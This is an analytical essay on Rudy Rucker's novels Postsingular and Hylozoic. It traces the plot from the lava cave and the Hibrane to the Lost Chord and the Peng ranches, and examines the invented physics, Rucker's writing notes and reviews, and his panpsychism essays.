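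Rucker revised the ending heavily in February 2007, so the printed book may differ from his outline for the last chapters. In the outline, the Pig gets its chance after Thuy and Jayjay steal the ark from Luty's laboratory. They can't smash it without freeing the nants, so they teleport with it to a lava cave deep under Easter Island, where nobody else can follow. But the laboratory's varnish had also been hiding the ark from the Pig, and the cave contains orphids. The Pig scrambles the couple's view of the orphidnet, which they need for teleporting, and tells them they will starve unless they open the ark. Ond had built the orphids to block anyone, including himself, from tampering with that view.

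They give in, and Jayjay opens the ark. A booby trap covers him in the same kind of glittering sludge that covered the dead gamer. Only the transparent container now separates the Pig from the nants.

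## What changes when matter itself becomes conscious?

The printed ending of *Postsingular* keeps the scene in the lava cave, but the Big Pig gets its way with a swarm of stinging plastic insects instead of the threat of starvation. It plans to improve the nants until midnight and then release them. Meanwhile it holds Jayjay hostage and lets Thuy go for help. In her despair, she sees how to finish her novel and remembers the last twist of Chu's Knot, a mental picture of a woven bracelet that encodes the way to a parallel world. Ond and Chu have lived there since the night the orphids got loose.

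### The Hibrane and the harp

The parallel world is the Hibrane, and ours is the Lobrane. In string theory, a brane can be a sheet of space to which all visible matter sticks, with other sheets nearby in a direction we can't see. Rucker borrowed the arrangement from the physicist Lisa Randall, whose model places a second brane about 37 Planck lengths from ours. The Planck length is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to fail. Sizes on the two branes differ by a factor of *e*ᴷ, where *K* is the distance between them in Planck lengths and *e* is about 2.718. At 37 Planck lengths the factor is about 10¹⁶, which Randall chose to explain why gravity is so weak. Rucker wanted his travellers to be gnomes, so he chose a factor of six and worked backwards to a distance of 1.8 Planck lengths. As he understood Randall, a real traveller would shrink or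 grow to fit the new surroundings, but he ignored this because it would have made the trip disappointing.

Thuy therefore arrives one foot tall, dense enough to kick a hole in a wall and six times as fast as the giants around her. Ond and Chu have spent two months and twenty-four days there, while nearly a year and a half has passed at home.

The Hibraners have no digital computers. They can read minds and teleport, and they forget nothing. Their furniture also keeps memories, and an old couch can show Thuy the feel of everyone who has sat on it in twenty years. Ond and Chu have programmed a video game on the water running from a tap. Ond says the flow of water at home is also complex enough to run any program, but only in theory. In the Hibrane it works because every place keeps a record of its past states.

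The tap matters because it gives Ond his plan for saving the Earth. He reasons that if ordinary matter had this kind of memory, nobody would need to grind up the planet for more. Gizmodo's reviewer thought the Hibrane felt like "just another bizarre idea-spike" in a novel full of them, a description that fits the flowers that argue about their colour better than it fits the tap.

Gladax, the mayor of the Hibrane's San Francisco, owns a gold harp that jams telepathy when she strikes a certain chord. Ond and Chu guess that the right chord, played on Earth, would do the opposite and give our world the Hibrane's powers. Their reasoning is weak, since a machine that jams radio signals can't necessarily receive them, but they have no better idea. Thuy lets Gladax catch her in a net, breaks out and runs off with the harp. On the way home she loses it to the subbies, carnivorous plants that live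 below the Planck length and have already eaten Jeff Luty. She gets it back and fights her way out by playing it, though she doesn't know the chord she needs.

### Lazy eight

String theory requires more dimensions than we can see, and physicists usually suppose that the extra ones are curled into loops too small to notice. Ond counts ten dimensions, six of them curled. Unrolling the eighth gives every point in space an endless line for storing information. The Hibraners call this "lazy eight", after the infinity sign.

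An endless line is a poor memory if reading it takes forever. Jayjay solves this problem during the sixty simulated years that the Pig puts him through in the cave, where he becomes a physicist. He proves that a mind could scan the first metre in 0.9 seconds, the second in 0.09, the third in 0.009 and so on. The total time is

0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + … = 0.999… = 1 second.

By the tenth metre, though, the scan is moving almost four times as fast as light. Ond's version avoids this by shrinking the distances instead, so that the whole infinite line fits into one metre. Each stretch is a tenth as long as the one before, and the thirty-sixth is shorter than the Planck length. A physicist would stop there, but Rucker has already put a desert full of hungry plants below that scale.

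All the lines also meet at a single point at infinity. Jayjay compares it to the vanishing point of a painting, moved so that it lies next to every spot on the canvas. Since everything touches this point, anything can reach anything else, which explains the telepathy and teleportation.

A Sci Fi Wire review that Rucker quotes on his page for *Hylozoic* praises the "cutting-edge hard-science basis" of the world's transformation. But in his notes on lazy eight, Rucker wrote that "made-up math bullshit" sounds as real to a lay reader as genuine mathematical physics, and that inventing it makes his life easier.

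### The Lost Chord and the second nant attack

Thuy reaches the cave fifteen minutes before midnight. Jayjay believes he heard the right chord, the Lost Chord, at the end of his simulated life, but he can't play it on the harp. The Pig calls his results on unlimited memory "quite fine" but still won't wait. It counts about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to play the instrument and suggests it might find the chord once the nants have enlarged its mind.

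That hope looks unrealistic on Rucker's own figures. If each of the orphidnet's operations could test one way of playing, trying them all would take about 10⁶³ seconds. An Earth made of nants would still need around 10⁵² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The Pig would need a method much cleverer than trial and error, and nothing suggests that more nants would provide one.

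Jayjay steals an atomic bomb to destroy the nants, but the Pig's plastic servant breaks it. The servant can't break the nants' container. A subbie expects a planet of nants to be easier to eat, so it sends up a root with a drop of the only liquid that dissolves the container's walls. The nants escape and defeat the orphids that attack them. Jayjay and Thuy teleport to San Francisco with the harp, and soon Easter Island is nearly gone. While they are making love, Jayjay is at last calm enough to touch the harp's mind. He finds that it has known the chord all along and only wanted him to ask.

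When he plays it, the eighth dimension unrolls around the whole Earth. Air, trees, flames and veins of stone become conscious, and Rucker calls their minds silps. The silps copy all the data in the nants and the orphids, then tear both to pieces with air currents, small quakes and electromagnetic fields. The Pig returns from the copied data as part of Gaia, the planet's mind. It is the part that people can most easily talk to.

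Ond's argument about memory explains why the Pig no longer wants the nants, but the nants are already eating the Pacific, and Rucker needs the silps to stop them by force. He prepares for this in the Hibrane, where the air shredded the visitors' orphids on arrival. But the chord gives memory to every point on Earth, presumably including the points inside the nants, and the chapter doesn't explain why memory helps the wind more than it helps the nants.

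The orphids lose their purpose because space itself now lets anyone see anything, contact anyone and remember everything without a coating of machines. In a September 2006 blog post, *I Finish Postsingular*, Rucker said one of the book's themes was escaping the digital age while still getting "to keep the info goodies". He also said the search for the chord stands for trying to write the perfect scene. Knowing the theory doesn't help much with either, he wrote, and "finally you just go play it".

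This makes the second rescue a different kind of solution from the first. Ond's reversal of the nants had its difficulties, but it used a real property of some computers. The second attack fails because a very old alien instrument decides to help. Rucker argues against turning the Earth into nants, but his alternative is a gift that nobody could plan to receive.

### A brook with a memory

The reasoning behind the silps came out of an exchange with John Walker, the software developer who ran the Fourmilab website. Walker had argued in an essay that life depends on digital memory. Rucker took his reasoning to be that life is universal computation, the ability to imitate any other computation given the right input, and that universal computation requires digital memory. Rucker thought that a brook, a flame or a swaying tree was probably already capable of universal computation. But he agreed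 that a brook isn't alive in the usual sense, and decided that what it lacked was RAM, memory in which a computer can store something and find it again. He summed this up as "life = universal computation + digital RAM".

The formula also helps fill a gap in Rucker's case against computronium. He had conceded that nobody can get instructions into ordinary matter or answers out of it, and a brook that can store and recall its past states is at least closer to being usable. However, by the same formula a cheap laptop is alive. In the next paragraph of the notes, Rucker moves from "alive" to "conscious" with no argument except that quantum computation is everywhere. Adding memory to a waterfall might give it a record of its past, but it isn't obvious why that would give it feelings.

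Rucker planned the novel's two worlds as thesis and antithesis. Earth would have rich, unpredictable natural processes with no memory, and machines would be eating it. The Hibrane would have no machines, and its natural processes would remember everything but be tame and predictable. The synthesis would come when the beezies, the minds of the orphidnet, moved into nature. The September 2006 draft still ends this way, with "once-digital" spirits of earth, air, fire and water crushing the nanomachines. In the published novel, the silps wake up by themselves, and the Hibrane's water is wild enough to run Ond's game.

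| | Complex natural processes | Memory in matter | Easily searchable records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth before the chord | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Hibrane as planned | No | Yes | No |
| The Hibrane in print | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earth after the chord | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The machines therefore now contribute only good search to the synthesis. While in the Hibrane, Thuy notices that its telepathy is far less organised than the orphidnet, and the Pig brings the orphidnet's organisation to Gaia.

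### *Hylozoic* and the theft of gnarl

The unrolling stops at the edge of the Earth's gravity, but astronomers who now know what to look for find other unrolled zones among the nearby stars. *Hylozoic*, which Rucker first called *After Everything Woke Up*, begins among people learning to live with talkative objects. In *PsiPunk*, a lecture he gave in Amsterdam in April 2007 while writing the book, Rucker described stones that enjoy being part of a wall because they get to live half a metre off the ground. He also described a stream that makes your trowel twist and cut your hand if you urinate near it.

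Kirkus Reviews (2009) noted that universal telepathy leaves little or no privacy, so the end of the orphids hasn't solved that problem. Jayjay, who used to lose himself in the Big Pig, is still an addict, now hooked on the "high" of communion with Gaia. Chu is using telepathy to overcome his fixations, while Thuy, now married to Jayjay, continues to write.

During one of his sessions, Jayjay meets a talking pitchfork named Groovy, the partner of the harp, whose name is Lovva. Groovy betrays him to the Pekklet, an alien who entangles its quantum state with his and makes him reprogram large blocks of matter. Whatever he reprograms loses its gnarl, the lively unpredictability that Rucker prizes. The Peng, a race of alien birds, can then project themselves into the affected region and settle there.

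In the outline in *Writing Notes for Hylozoic* (Rucker, 2009), which differs in places from the finished book, the Peng's bodies on Earth exist only as long as the surrounding atoms keep computing them. Chu compares them to ice sculptures in a blast furnace, with countless gnats repairing them from moment to moment. One settlement, or "ranch", uses 10⁴³ atoms, enough to make a cube of rock about fifty kilometres on a side. To break it up, Chu recites the atoms while Jayjay frees them one by one. They expect to finish in two minutes, at a rate of nearly 10⁴¹ atoms a second, with the help of an infinite memory.

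They don't finish, because the Peng seize control of Jayjay again and make him undo his own work. Two human estate agents then push him from place to place in a wheelchair, opening ranches for a fee, and a Virginia congregation hails him as the Sleeping Savior. A Peng disguised as a dead preacher's wife tells the worshippers that gnarl is much the same as original sin, and that people on the ranches "don't question every little piss-ant thing". The Peng's enemies warn that a few years on a ranch would leave humans unable to think in any lively way.

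Those enemies are the Hrull, flying manta rays the size of ships, and they have their own reasons for helping. In the outline, they teach Chu the signal that restores gnarl, but they also want him as a "pusher", a crew member who travels inside them and becomes addicted to a gel. BookBrowse's synopsis describes the visitors as property developers, slavers and some who just want to help, and raises the question of how to tell them apart.

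Jayjay and Thuy escape to the Hibrane. At the end of *Postsingular*, the Hibraners had pushed the two worlds' timelines apart to keep the nants out, and in the outline this throws the couple back to 's-Hertogenbosch in 1496, before the Hibrane had telepathy. The Peng can't reach Jayjay there. The harp has landed in the town too, and the painter Hieronymus Bosch is restoring the picture on it that the subbies ate. Thuy had already seen that picture in Gladax's house, five centuries in the future, and wondered why the two lovers in it looked familiar.

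Publishers Weekly also lists witch-hunters and modern fundamentalists among the dangers, and says the heroes must keep Gaia, the planet itself, from "going volcanic". To prepare for the book, Rucker painted a triptych whose right-hand panel shows Thuy and Jayjay flying towards the top of a "transfinite" beanstalk, which continues past infinity. The last chapter in the outline is also called "Transfinite". Publishers Weekly found the ending so confusing "that even his characters complain".

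Other reviewers minded the confusion less. Kirkus Reviews called the novel "serious, uproarious fun", and Locus found its future hopeful. Gizmodo's *Rudy Rucker's Hylozoic Even Weirder Than His Last Book* compares parts of the novel to a drug-induced comic strip but finds the story of a marriage underneath.

The Peng also expose a gap in the first novel's argument. Ond and Jayjay say that with unlimited memory in every crevice, nobody has a reason to take the Earth apart. But a computer also needs processing, and as they describe lazy eight, it gives each piece of matter far more storage than processing. The Peng want the processing, so they leave the rocks in place and take over their computation. This makes a ranch a kind of computronium, though it still looks like California. In Rucker's formula for life, the chord supplies the memory and the Peng steal the computation. Becoming conscious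 hasn't protected the matter, because the Pekklet commands it through a person it can talk to.

### How far does Rucker mean it?

According to the log in his notes, Rucker finished a short story called "Panpsychism Proved" on 5 December 2005 and began an essay on the same subject the next day. He wrote the essay for Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one question a year. The question for 2006 was "What is your dangerous idea?" About three weeks after finishing the essay, he decided to write *Postsingular* as a novel.

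In *Mind is a universally distributed quality*, Rucker (2006) says that stars, chairs, scraps of paper and molecules each have a mind with the same "inner glow" as a human's. He accepts that a brain carries out a deterministic computation that another computer could copy. But he also senses something more, the bare feeling of existing, and sees no reason to reserve it for humans or even for living things. He compares the world to a stained-glass window with one light shining through many panes.

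Rucker considers three physical processes that might accompany a mind. One is the collapse of a quantum state, which he doubts because he expects a deterministic theory to replace quantum mechanics. The philosopher David Skrbina proposed another. If each measurable property of an object is treated as an axis, the object's whole state is a single moving point, which might correspond to the unity of a mind. Rucker himself suggests universal computation, which he says even an electron might perform if something fed it a steady stream of structured input, much as a person listens to music.

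Rucker then asks whether all this is "a distinction without a difference", since the word "mind" may add nothing if a rock's mind is just its computation. He replies that with some effort he can see the objects in a room glowing with inner light, and that he feels less alone when he does. This is an honest answer but weak evidence, because people can also feel for a puppet while watching the hand inside it.

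Rucker proposes testing panpsychism by telepathy with a rock, perhaps by entangling its state with a person's, and says that contact would prove it. Entanglement alone can't carry a message, and even if the person received something, they would still have to work out whether the rock had felt it or only caused it. In the Hibrane, Thuy makes this kind of contact with a couch and a light bulb, and nobody questions whether they feel what she receives.

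Another difference is that the rock already has an inner life in Rucker's Edge essay, but needs a memory upgrade to have one in *Postsingular*. The two accounts fit together if matter has always felt something but can't remember or communicate this until the eighth dimension unrolls. In his notes, however, Rucker makes the stronger claim that the upgrade makes objects conscious.

Rucker never seems to have doubted that rocks have minds, but over one spring and summer he couldn't settle whether anyone would ever talk to them. In *PsiPunk*, he told his audience to think of hylozoism and telepathy as "dreams to beckon us forward" into new technology rather than as things "we actually expect to achieve". Three months later, according to the log in the *Hylozoic* notes, he finished "The Great Awakening", which presents nearly the same future as a forecast. The following January he wrote an essay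 called "Everything Is Alive" for a Japanese physics journal.
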